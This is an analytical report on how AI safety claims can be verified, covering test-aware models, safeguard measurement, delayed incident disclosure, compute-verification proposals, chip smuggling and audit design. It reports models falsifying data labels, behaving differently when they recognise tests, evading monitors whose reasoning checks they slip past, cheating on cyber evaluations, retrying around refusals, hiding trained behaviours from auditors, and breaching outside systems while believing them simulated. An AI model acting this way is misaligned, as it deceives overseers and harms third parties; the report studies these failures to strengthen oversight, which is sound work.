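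Outside testers have only the time and access that the developer gives them. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with Astra. For two of them it had high-volume access to a version whose written reasoning (chain of thought) it could read. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo nevertheless said that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, partly because it had so little time. Readers who saw Astra's rate without that caveat would be more confident in the model than Apollo was.

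Test results also depend on which version of a model the tester gets. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, Astra scored 63%, below the 80% that OpenAI uses as a sign of high risk. But the model refused many questions, and counting refusals as correct answers raised its score to 90%. The 63% therefore partly reflects the safeguards, and 90% is an upper bound on what the model knows. AISI has also found that capability scores change when testers let a model use more computing power.

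OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra deliberately doing badly on a test, so a low capability score is weaker evidence than a high one. High scores can also be misleading, since AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### Models that can tell they are being tested

A model that can tell tests from real use could behave better when tested, much as polluters cut emissions on monitored days. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness.

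In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test (413 did) or from real use (333 did). They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give a score of 0.5, and perfect discrimination would give 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three leading American companies in the study scored higher than that company's older ones.

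These scores depend on how researchers ask. A set of questions that works well for one model can underestimate another's score by up to 0.08. In a smaller experiment by Li and colleagues, every judge model rated transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, so the mix of transcripts can change which model seems most aware. The study measures only how well models can tell tests from real use when asked, not how often they consider the question during an ordinary test.

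How often a model recognises tests when asked and how often it mentions them unprompted can move in opposite directions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites AISI's tests of two Anthropic models. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and its successor, Opus 4.6, did so 45.5% of the time, but the rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A developer that counted only unprompted mentions would have concluded that awareness had fallen by about four fifths. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six open-weight models it examined distinguish evaluation from deployment internally, regardless of what they write.

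A model's awareness that it is being tested invalidates the test only if it changes what the model does. The best evidence that it does is an experiment that Apollo Research and OpenAI published in September 2025. The researchers inserted reasoning about being evaluated into a model's chain of thought, or removed it, and the rate of covert actions changed. Because they controlled which runs contained this reasoning, the change cannot be due to good behavior being easier on test-like tasks.

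Apollo found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest setting the figure was 50.6%. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test and never mistakes real use for one. If a is the share of test runs it recognises, and those runs are otherwise like the rest, then

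measured rate of misbehaviour = (1 − a) × rate in real use

If Astra recognised 50.6% of the runs as tests and never falsified labels in those runs, its 0.17% rate of falsifying labels would become about 0.34% in use. To reach Sol's 36%, Astra would have to recognise about 99.5% of the runs. The rate of awareness that Apollo detected is therefore far too low to explain the difference between the two models. But Apollo may have missed many cases, because models can recognise a test without writing anything about it.

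To make its tests more like real use, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees' sessions and had two models, Astra and Sol, continue each one from the same point with simulated tools. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's continuations and 73 of Sol's. The gap was about the same when OpenAI left out tasks where either model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated. The simulation was fairly realistic, since a model asked to pick out the real session chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with 50% if it were guessing.

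This design removes any difference in what users asked for, but the monitor may still have been better at detecting misbehaviour in one model than in the other. It relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its behaviour than Sol's does. If the monitor were 47% as likely to catch misbehaviour by Astra as by Sol, the two models would have misbehaved equally often. OpenAI's results neither show nor rule out that detection fell that far on these tasks.

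Believing that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. During a test in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model had been told it had no internet access, and in its reasoning it repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic later reran parts of the session with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

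Anthropic then recreated the situation in a simulation, where Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They might therefore behave better in real use than in the test, or they might treat real systems as simulated ones, as Mythos 5 did.

### What low recorded misuse can mean

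Developers also point to low rates of misuse as a sign that their safeguards work. A company records misuse only if somebody attempts it, the safeguards fail to stop it and the company notices. In the invented example below, a filter, stricter rules on who gets access and worse monitoring each reduce recorded misuse by 90%.

| | Attempts | Successful attempts | Successes the company detects |
|---|---|---|---|
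| Starting point | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| A filter blocks 90% of attempts | 1,000 | 100 | 50 |
| Vetting keeps out users who make 90% of attempts | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Detection falls from 50% to 5% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 |

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simultaneously reserved the most powerful cyber features for a small group of testers, strengthened its filters, trained the model to be more cautious with users it flags as high-risk, and added monitoring. If recorded misuse is low, that figure will not show which of these changes was responsible. Comparing the chosen testers with the general public would not show this either, because the testers face fewer restrictions but are also less likely to want to cause harm. They could therefore misuse the model less, which would make the restrictions look counterproductive.

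Controls on who can use a model can also fail. OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, reports that unauthorised users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model through a contractor. A record of approved users only would leave them out.

To isolate a safeguard's effect, evaluators have to run the same model on the same tasks with the safeguard on and off. OpenAI did this with a policy that tells the model when to pause and ask for a user's approval. It tested models in realistic workplace software and counted outcomes such as unauthorised purchases and data leaks.

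| Model | Bad outcomes without the policy | Bad outcomes with it | Effect of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% | −10.8 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% | −0.4 points |

Adding the policy to Astra accounts for only 0.4 of the 15.8 points by which Astra with the policy outperformed Sol without it, and that 0.4 could be chance. Someone who compared only those two results might credit the policy with the whole improvement. OpenAI had trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions and to follow such policies, so there was less for the instructions to improve. The same safeguard can have a large effect on one model and almost none on the next, so a developer cannot assume that an earlier estimate still holds.

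Tests like this have an advantage over arms inspections. A developer can run a model thousands of times from the same starting point, with and without the safeguard, so researchers can directly estimate the safeguard's effect on those tasks. They cannot learn from these tests how real attackers would respond, such as by giving up, trying again or switching to another company's model.

In July 2026, AISI ran seven models 122 times in cyber tests on simulated networks with live internet access. In 19 cases, agents took unsanctioned action on the real internet. OpenAI says AISI switched off the cyber filters on OpenAI's model to measure its underlying capability. The tests therefore show what can happen without the filters, but AISI would have to repeat the same challenges with them on to measure how much they help.

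The agents in those tests had no explicit instructions on how they could use the internet, which AISI considers a possible cause. In AISI's later simulations with Astra, malicious behaviour fell from 60 of 499 runs (12%) to 2 of 500 (0.4%) when AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly. However, the most serious case in July involved Mythos 5, which might respond differently to such instructions.

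Anthropic replayed recorded sessions to check whether its safeguards would have stopped its own incidents. The cyber filters it ships with a later model would have blocked all three main incidents, and a filter for autonomous coding would have blocked two of them. One new monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Replaying a session keeps the model and the task fixed, but it cannot show what the model would have done after the block. In a separate OpenAI test, Sol tried to get round a refusal in 5% of runs, usually by retrying a similar command.

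### Incidents that came to light later

Testing before release also misses behaviour that takes time to appear. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most concerning behaviour of an earlier Mythos model appeared only in monitored internal use after the tests. Anyone judging a developer by its incidents has to allow for the time it takes to find and disclose them.

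| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When it became public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent in training got past internet restrictions | 20 September | 25 September | 5 days |
| Agents in AISI's tests acted against real people and organisations | 25–28 July | 4 August | About a week |
| Anthropic's models breached three organisations | April at the earliest | 30 July | Up to four months |
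| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breached outside systems | January | September | About eight months |

In March, Anthropic's public record showed no breaches, although one had already occurred. It showed three at the end of July and four in September. The press also reported in September that an experimental OpenAI model had accessed an Australian health system database. OpenAI was still reviewing its models' past actions and said it could find more incidents.

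The delays in the table are probably shorter than the true average, because the incidents that take longest to find are the least likely to be known yet. Suppose two incidents happen every month, one of which becomes public after a month and the other after eight. At the end of the year, 15 of the 24 are public, with an average delay of 2.9 months instead of the true 4.5. The record shows two incidents a month from January to April, one a month from May to November and none in December, so an analyst could easily conclude that safety had improved.

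How long an incident stays hidden depends partly on who is looking for it. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the January breach. The company found the breach in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Preparing for this outside investigation led to the discovery, although Anthropic might have found the breach later anyway. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. This is much stronger evidence than the first search provided that no other such cases exist, though an automated scan can still miss things.

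A developer with no disclosed incidents may simply not have searched this hard, or may have no embedded evaluators to notice them.

Later investigation can also change how a known incident is interpreted. In July Anthropic described its three breaches as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe their targets were simulated. After rerunning parts of the sessions and examining the models' internal activity, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It also said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models wrote. AISI published its follow-up on Mythos 5 on 23 October, almost three months after its tests.

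## Verifying computing power: proposals and the record of chip export controls

A model may recognise that it is being tested, which makes the results hard to interpret. The computing power used to train a model, or "compute", is easier to observe. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, and inspectors can count chips and visit the buildings that house them. Researchers have therefore proposed international agreements that would limit large training runs and check compliance by monitoring the hardware.

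No government had announced such an agreement by early December 2026. The United States and China agreed in September to continue talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents, but experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the talks to cover comprehensive AI governance. The two countries' leaders later reached an understanding that humans must stay involved in military decisions, but it did not appear in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The available evidence therefore comes from engineering studies, comparisons with nuclear inspections, and American controls on chip exports.

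### How compute accounting would work

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that inspectors start by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. It proposes tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to find, because the chip supply chain is narrow.

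Each data centre would then keep a register of what its chips did. The verifier would check the register by rerunning part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. Finally, the operator would have to show that the unexplained chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour) are too few for a forbidden training run.

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which can supply 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. If the verifier accounts for 95% of those hours, 1.08 million remain unexplained. If the smallest forbidden run needs 5 million, the operator cannot have hidden one in the unexplained hours. But five such data centres leave a total of 5.4 million chip-hours unexplained, which is enough if their owner can split the run efficiently. If better training methods cut the requirement to 1 million, the unexplained hours at a single data centre are enough. About 2,300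 chips missing from the inventory could also complete the 5-million-hour run in the same 90 days.

### What the engineering studies assume

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into checking declared uses of compute and ruling out undeclared ones. They describe six layers of verification: security features built into chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A full version of any layer could verify compliance on its own, so a cheat would have to defeat all six. But cheats could probably evade the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes could start sooner, although their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal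 those people are.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately choose assumptions that make verification difficult. They assume that developers can train a model across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that training methods improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that an agreement may have to cover that work too.

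| Study | Assumption about governments | Assumption about the difficulty | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Extreme shared risks can lead even rivals to cooperate | States are determined to hide violations | Six layers are plausible, but the technical ones need much more research |
| Scher and Thiergart | They have substantial political will | Well-resourced states try to cheat | Verification is probably feasible even soon, though most methods need years of research |
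| Harack and colleagues | They make five years of serious effort | The four pessimistic assumptions above | Rules on data-centre computing are not verifiable today but would be after that effort |

Harack and colleagues are pessimistic about how hard verification would be, not about whether governments would want it. Even part of Scher and Thiergart's technical conclusion depends on political will, because they expect inspectors with more physical access to make up for missing technology.

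All three studies therefore address whether governments could verify an agreement if they wanted to, but none estimates how much verification would change what governments do. A government that spends five years installing monitors in its own data centres may already be so worried about large training runs that it would limit them even without verification. Another might be just as worried but keep training larger models for fear that its rivals would overtake it. Verification would add little for the first government but might be decisive for the second, as Baker and colleagues hope. Both governments could build the same regime and have the same compliance record.

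If training methods improve, developers can build more capable models without exceeding a fixed limit on compute, so the limit could restrain them less even while compliance stays high. Baker and colleagues accept that verifying compliance with a technical rule does not show that the rule reduces the danger.

### The comparison with nuclear inspections

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would let governments stop large training runs, and takes the IAEA as one of its models. It cites the IAEA's discovery of Iran's undeclared nuclear activities and of discrepancies in North Korea's declarations to show that the agency's methods make non-compliance detectable in practice.

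We cannot estimate the detection probability from these examples, because they leave out the violations inspectors missed, such as Iraq's hidden programme before 1991 and North Korea's later enrichment work. Even the Iranian example needs qualifying, because an opposition group publicly revealed the enrichment site at Natanz in 2002, before inspectors first went there. Both governments also broke the rules despite the inspections, so in both cases inspections failed to deter a violation.

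Refused inspections are missing from the list too. Al Ramiah and colleagues discuss North Korea's withdrawal from the treaty as an enforcement problem, but it is also a verification problem, because inspectors who have to leave find no further violations. Baker and colleagues note that a regime could presume that a party refusing to cooperate has broken the rules, or could make the refusal itself a violation. Making refusal a violation is safer, because Iraq obstructed inspectors when it had no banned weapons.

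There is still a good case for the analogy. Nuclear programmes and advanced AI both depend on specialised equipment from a small number of suppliers, and both have peaceful uses, so governments can offer access to the technology in return for restraint. The IAEA's accounting for nuclear material resembles compute accounting. The agency's detections also show that inspectors can catch a state trying to hide something.

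However, chips differ from uranium in ways that make verification harder. Inspectors can find traces of enriched uranium long after the work has stopped, but a chip may keep no trace of a finished training run unless someone logged it. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb is also fairly stable, while the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. Al Ramiah and colleagues recognise the second problem and suggest that experts revise the limits regularly.

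### Why better monitoring can make agreement harder

In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. According to Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, both numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept rather than seismology. The treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests, which would have required intrusive inspections. Its compliance record therefore cannot show whether the parties would have complied with a ban on underground tests.

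Daley warns that AI could make this kind of disagreement worse. He imagines the United States and China agreeing to declare every training run above a certain size. To check the declarations, each side might want data on the other's chips, network traffic and workloads. That data could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do military work.

Better AI analysis would help the monitor both detect violations and learn these secrets. Because a rival could store the data and analyse it later with better systems, the inspected government would share less. That would leave more doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents of the agreement could use to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks would increase the fear of spying. In Coe and Vaynman's model, this corresponds to a technology that raises both the probability of detection and the military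 value of what inspectors learn.

This argument is hypothetical, and better satellites seem to have had the opposite effect before the SALT I agreement. Daley wants monitoring systems designed so that the inspected side can confirm what they collect, keep and pass on. If such a system worked, better technology could make agreement easier, but he considers the system unproven against a hostile state.

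Daley also stresses that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. A country that expects a lasting advantage from winning the AI race has little reason to give its rival early warning. If he is right, an agreement is most likely between governments that both doubt they can win outright, and their compliance would be a poor guide to how a more confident government would behave.

### How many chips reach China despite export controls

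The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. China never agreed to these controls, and the companies they cover did not volunteer, so the record includes many people with a strong incentive to cheat. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggests using export controls to test methods that could later support international AI agreements. These controls can test whether a method detects a chip that somebody has moved and is trying to hide. But most of the checks concern a chip's location and owner, which are easier to establish than what it is computing.

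Estimates of smuggling differ greatly, partly because they count different things. C4ADS, a research group funded mostly by the US government, counted only shipments whose records name a restricted chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compares Chinese and Malaysian trade records. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) simulate total smuggling from known cases and market reports. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis has not disclosed how many chips its estimate covers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*.

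| Source | What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| C4ADS | Documented shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia | $13.4 million |
| Epoch AI, trade records | Server imports China recorded from Malaysia in 2024–25, minus the exports Malaysia recorded | $3.2 billion |
| CNAS | Chips smuggled in 2024 | About 140,000 (10,000 to several hundred thousand) |
| Epoch AI, simulation | Computing capacity smuggled through 2025, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
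| SemiAnalysis | Restricted Nvidia hardware that has reached China | Over 1.5 gigawatts, perhaps 1.5 million chips |

Epoch AI's simulation combines two methods. One starts with alleged diversions amounting to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduces this figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then divides it by the share of smuggling it estimates has been detected. Nobody has measured that share. Epoch AI puts it between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%, drawing on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 100,000 of the known chips reached China, a detection rate of 10% would imply a total of 1 million, and a rate of 80% would imply 125,000.

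The other method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. Its median estimate is 700,000 chips, compared with 530,000 from the diversions. The two estimates only weakly confirm each other, because both ranges are very wide, both methods rely on news reports, and some of the same chips appear in both. CNAS's similar result adds little independent support, since Epoch AI borrowed much of its seller model from CNAS.

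The trade gap is useful because it does not depend on what investigators have found. But customs records can differ for innocent reasons, such as different treatment of goods in transit, and not every server contains restricted chips.

### Why court cases also measure enforcement

US prosecutors have brought roughly six chip-smuggling cases, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have*. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* quotes Nvidia's claim that diversion is insignificant, at "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases". But court cases include only the smuggling that investigators discovered and prosecutors chose to pursue. If the chips in those cases make up 0.5% of Nvidia's controlled products, the total smuggled share would be 2% if the cases cover a quarter of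 all smuggling, and 5% if they cover a tenth.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity but roughly a third of China's. Smuggling can therefore be a small part of Nvidia's business and still greatly weaken the export controls.

Two alleged cases account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's list. One involves employees of the server maker Super Micro, and the other involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that says it complies with export law. If neither case had been exposed, the list would total only about 30,000, even though the amount of alleged smuggling would have been the same.

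The Super Micro figure is uncertain. Prosecutors say an intermediary bought about $2.5 billion of servers, but they specify only about $510 million as diverted to China over a few weeks in 2025, according to Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China*. The defendants have not been convicted.

The number of smuggling cases found also depends on how much the government spends looking for them. CNAS estimated that smugglers in three reported cases probably made $140 million in profit, while the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, had an annual enforcement budget of $55 million. The Trump administration has since requested $450 million for the whole bureau for 2027. If the extra money raises the detection rate enough, the bureau could find more smuggled chips even as smuggling falls, and the controls would appear to be failing.

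Prosecutions also lag behind violations. In October 2026 the Justice Department announced the arrest of Greg Lui, a company owner accused of helping to send more than $300 million of servers to China in 2023 and 2024. A rise in prosecutions in 2026 may therefore reflect smuggling from two or three years earlier.

Sellers' own inspections can produce false evidence of compliance. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case say the defendants used dummy servers to fool inspectors, and Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* says they allegedly removed labels from real machines with a hair dryer. Gregory Allen told a House committee in written testimony that smugglers copied serial numbers when they learned an inspection was coming. GZERO Media reports that Nvidia and Super Micro often leave the checks to local salespeople, who have an interest in future sales. The auditors in Gujarat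 had a similar conflict of interest.

Some warning signs can be detected without a site visit. Engadget reports that, according to officials who spoke to Bloomberg, the Thai company buying the Super Micro servers lacked the 100 megawatts of data-centre space needed to run them. Nvidia replied that a start-up's plan to grow is not a red flag.

### Checking a chip's location

A chip can help prove where it is by answering a signal from a server at a known place. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that modern AI chips can confirm their identity cryptographically, and that the reply time limits how far away the chip can be. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 km away. A slower reply does not prove that the chip has moved, because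 the network may have caused the delay.

Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracts a chip's secret key could make another device answer in its place. Avellar adds that the method gives little information while chips are in transit or storage. She suggests using it for routine checks and sending inspectors when something looks wrong.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to locate exported chips. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that the bill would accept inspections, sworn statements or location signals. These options could differ greatly in how likely they are to detect smuggling, since a shell company set up to smuggle chips would probably also sign a false statement. The semiconductor industry's trade association called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster,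 a congressman who sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply, but Nvidia has not confirmed this. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that in early December 2026 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, but it was not yet law.

On 30 November, before Congress had acted, Nvidia said it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying chips' locations, and would check customers' sites after delivery. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 chips. If customers could previously choose whether to install it, those planning to resell chips to China had good reason not to,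 so a clean record for these chips would show little. The new requirement reduces this selection among the providers it covers, but smugglers can still buy through other companies. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers that don't comply.

If smuggling falls in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much location checks contributed. Recent prosecutions may have broken up some smuggling networks, and the enforcement bureau may have more money. Demand for smuggled chips also changes with the rules on legal sales and the supply of Chinese alternatives. According to Epoch AI, smuggling increased from 2024 to 2025 partly because tighter export controls made it more attractive. Looser controls could therefore reduce smuggling even if the location checks did nothing.

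## Designing an AI verification regime whose effect can be measured, and forecasting it

A regulator who wants to know whether location checks reduce chip smuggling could introduce them at some data centres before others, in random order, and compare those that have the checks with those that don't yet. This comparison is impossible if every data centre gets the checks on the same day. The regulator also has to choose most of the designs below before the regime starts. To measure the regime's effect, the regulator needs a comparison that approximates what would have happened without it, and an estimate of the probability that it detects a violation.

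### Random choice and timing of inspections

AI companies still have a lot of influence over what outsiders inspect. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that four research organisations would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that one of them, METR, will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo Research can speak to, and that Transluce can see only the models, documents and researchers OpenAI has approved.

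To estimate how often a company breaks its rules, inspectors have to pick some runs at random from a complete list that includes abandoned runs. They can choose the rest by judgement. The largest run, for example, is a sensible place to look for danger, but it may not resemble the company's other runs. Suppose inspectors audit 40 of a company's 400 runs, 20 because they look risky and 20 at random, and find violations in 8 of the risky-looking runs and 2 of the random ones. Pooling all 40 audits would give an estimated violation rate of 25%, while the random audits alone give 10%, with a wide 95% interval of about 1% to 32% because there are so few of them.

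Random timing keeps a company from tidying up before a visit, as polluters did when they knew the monitoring schedule. But if every run faces the same chance of an audit, choosing runs and times at random doesn't show how inspection affects behaviour. To measure that effect, the chance has to vary, and the people concerned have to know what chance they face. Each quarter, a lottery could give half of a company's research teams a 50% chance of an audit and the other half 10%. Every team would still face some chance of inspection, which matters when a violation could be dangerous. As in the field experiments, the outcome would have to be measured equally well in both groups, for instance with automatic logs that no team can edit.

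### Phased introduction

Few inspectorates can start everywhere at once, so they lose little by choosing the order by lottery. Suppose a regulator begins inspecting six of 24 data centres each quarter, in random order. In the third quarter, it can compare the 18 it has started inspecting with the six still waiting. If the violation rate was 20% before the programme and is now 8% in the inspected centres, a before-and-after comparison would suggest that inspection cut the rate by 12 points. But if the rate in the waiting centres has also fallen, to 12%, inspection accounts for only 4 of those points, and better software or a scandal elsewhere could explain the other 8.

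This comparison understates the effect if the waiting centres clean up early because they know inspectors are coming. The regulator can limit this by announcing each group shortly before its turn, but it cannot hide that every centre will eventually be inspected. The comparison also ends once the last group starts, so it is of little use for measuring effects that take years to appear.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later, with no phase-in. The duty to publish and follow a safety framework, which the audits check, also starts on 1 January 2028.

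Other states' laws help separate the two. The law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois act broadly follows the Californian and New York laws, but that only Illinois requires an independent audit. For a developer those laws already cover, the audit will be the main change in 2028. Comparing such developers before and after that change would come closer to isolating the effect of auditing. But there would be no similar developers still awaiting an audit to compare them with, so the result would also reflect everything else that changed that year. Companies that qualify later would be a poor comparison group because they come under the law by growing, not by random selection.

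### Comparing companies just above and below a threshold

Many laws apply only to companies above a certain size. Companies just above that size should be much like those just below it, so if the two groups behave very differently, the law is probably the cause. This reasoning fails if companies can choose which group they are in.

In Spain, a special unit of the tax authority monitors firms that report more than €6 million in annual revenue. The unit has more auditors per taxpayer than the rest of the authority, but tax rates are the same above and below that threshold. *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2015) used accounts from 1995 to 2007, covering more than 80% of registered Spanish businesses with revenue between €3 million and €9 million, and found a cluster of firms just below €6 million. On average, firms had cut their reported revenue by €94,000, or about 1.6%, to avoid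 the unit. The firms that moved below the threshold had cut theirs by between €276,000 and €520,000.

A hypothetical example shows how this biases the comparison. Suppose 100 firms would naturally fall just above a threshold and 100 just below it, 40 firms in each group break the rules, and monitoring has no effect on violations. Then suppose 20 of the violators above the threshold shrink on paper to escape the auditors. The group below now has 120 firms, including 60 violators (50%), and the group above has 80 firms, including 20 violators (25%). Monitoring appears to halve the violation rate, although no firm has stopped breaking the rules.

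Analysts can leave out the firms nearest the threshold, or group firms by the size they were before anyone proposed the law. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez found that firms under the special unit reported average taxable profits of about 6%, compared with 5% for the others, and that the gap persisted well beyond the cluster. They take this as a sign that sorting alone does not explain the gap. However, firms far from the threshold also differ more in size, and the reason for using the threshold was that firms close to it are similar.

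The clustering is itself useful evidence, because firms would not bother to stay below the line unless they expected closer monitoring to leave them worse off. The clustering was stronger in industries that sell mainly to other businesses, where transactions leave more records for an auditor to follow.

The Illinois act covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It makes some evasion harder, because later fine-tuning counts towards the computing total and affiliates' revenue counts towards the revenue total. A developer could still stop a training run just below the computing threshold. Even if none did, only a few developers are likely to be near either threshold, and the result would apply to companies of that size rather than to the largest ones.

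### Independent re-checks

The Illinois act lets a developer choose and pay its own auditor, as plants in Gujarat did under the old system. The act prohibits payment that depends on the findings, and neither side can have a financial interest in the other. Auditors still have some reason to be lenient under these rules, and having a second auditor repeat part of the work would show whether they are.

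Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggest that an oversight body could repeat an audit using a separate auditor with equivalent access. They also suggest that independent watchdogs measure how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. The second auditor should not know the original result. The Houston Forensic Science Center (2015), which examines evidence for criminal cases, introduced this precaution for repeat firearms examinations.

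Re-checks can also help estimate how many violations both auditors missed. Suppose auditor A finds 12 violations, auditor B finds 10, and 6 violations are on both lists. A caught 6 of B's 10, so A's detection probability is about 60%. The estimated total is then 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20. Together the auditors found 16 different violations, so they both missed about four.

This calculation assumes that the violations A misses are no harder for B to find than the ones A catches. If a company keeps its worst violations out of the records that both auditors read, both will miss them, and their close agreement will make detection look better than it is.

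OpenAI's four assessors will not provide such a test if each examines a different subject with different access. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to host several evaluation organisations and let them publish how their conclusions differ. Giving two assessors the same small set of training runs to examine would make differences between their conclusions informative.

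### Planted violations

A more direct way to measure detection is to plant violations and count how many the inspectors find. The Houston laboratory mixes samples with known answers into its ordinary work. Its analysts are not told which samples are tests, and between 2015 and 2018 they recognised only 51 of the 901 planted samples they completed. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* describes how the programme should eventually yield an error rate for each of the six forensic disciplines it covers, as practised in that laboratory.

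If inspectors find 18 of 20 planted violations, their detection probability is about 90%, with a 95% interval of roughly 68–99%. If they also find real violations at 9% of sites, dividing by the detection probability gives an estimated true rate of 10%, with a range of about 9% to 13%. If they had instead found 90 of 100 planted violations, the interval for the detection probability would narrow to 82–95%.

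For AI auditors, the planted violation can be a model trained to misbehave. *AuditBench* (Conmy, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) presents 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secret loyalty to a country. The models do not confess when asked directly. The researchers gave an automated investigator different auditing tools and counted its successes. The most effective tools used other models to generate a wide variety of prompts. Success also depended heavily on the training method. Behaviours learned from synthetic documents were easier to detect than those learned from demonstrations, and more thorough training against confession made detection harder.

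An auditor therefore has no single detection probability. A score of 90% on easy plants may be a poor guide to how often the auditor would catch a developer or a model that is trying hard to hide something, so inspectors need plants of varying difficulty and should report the results for each kind.

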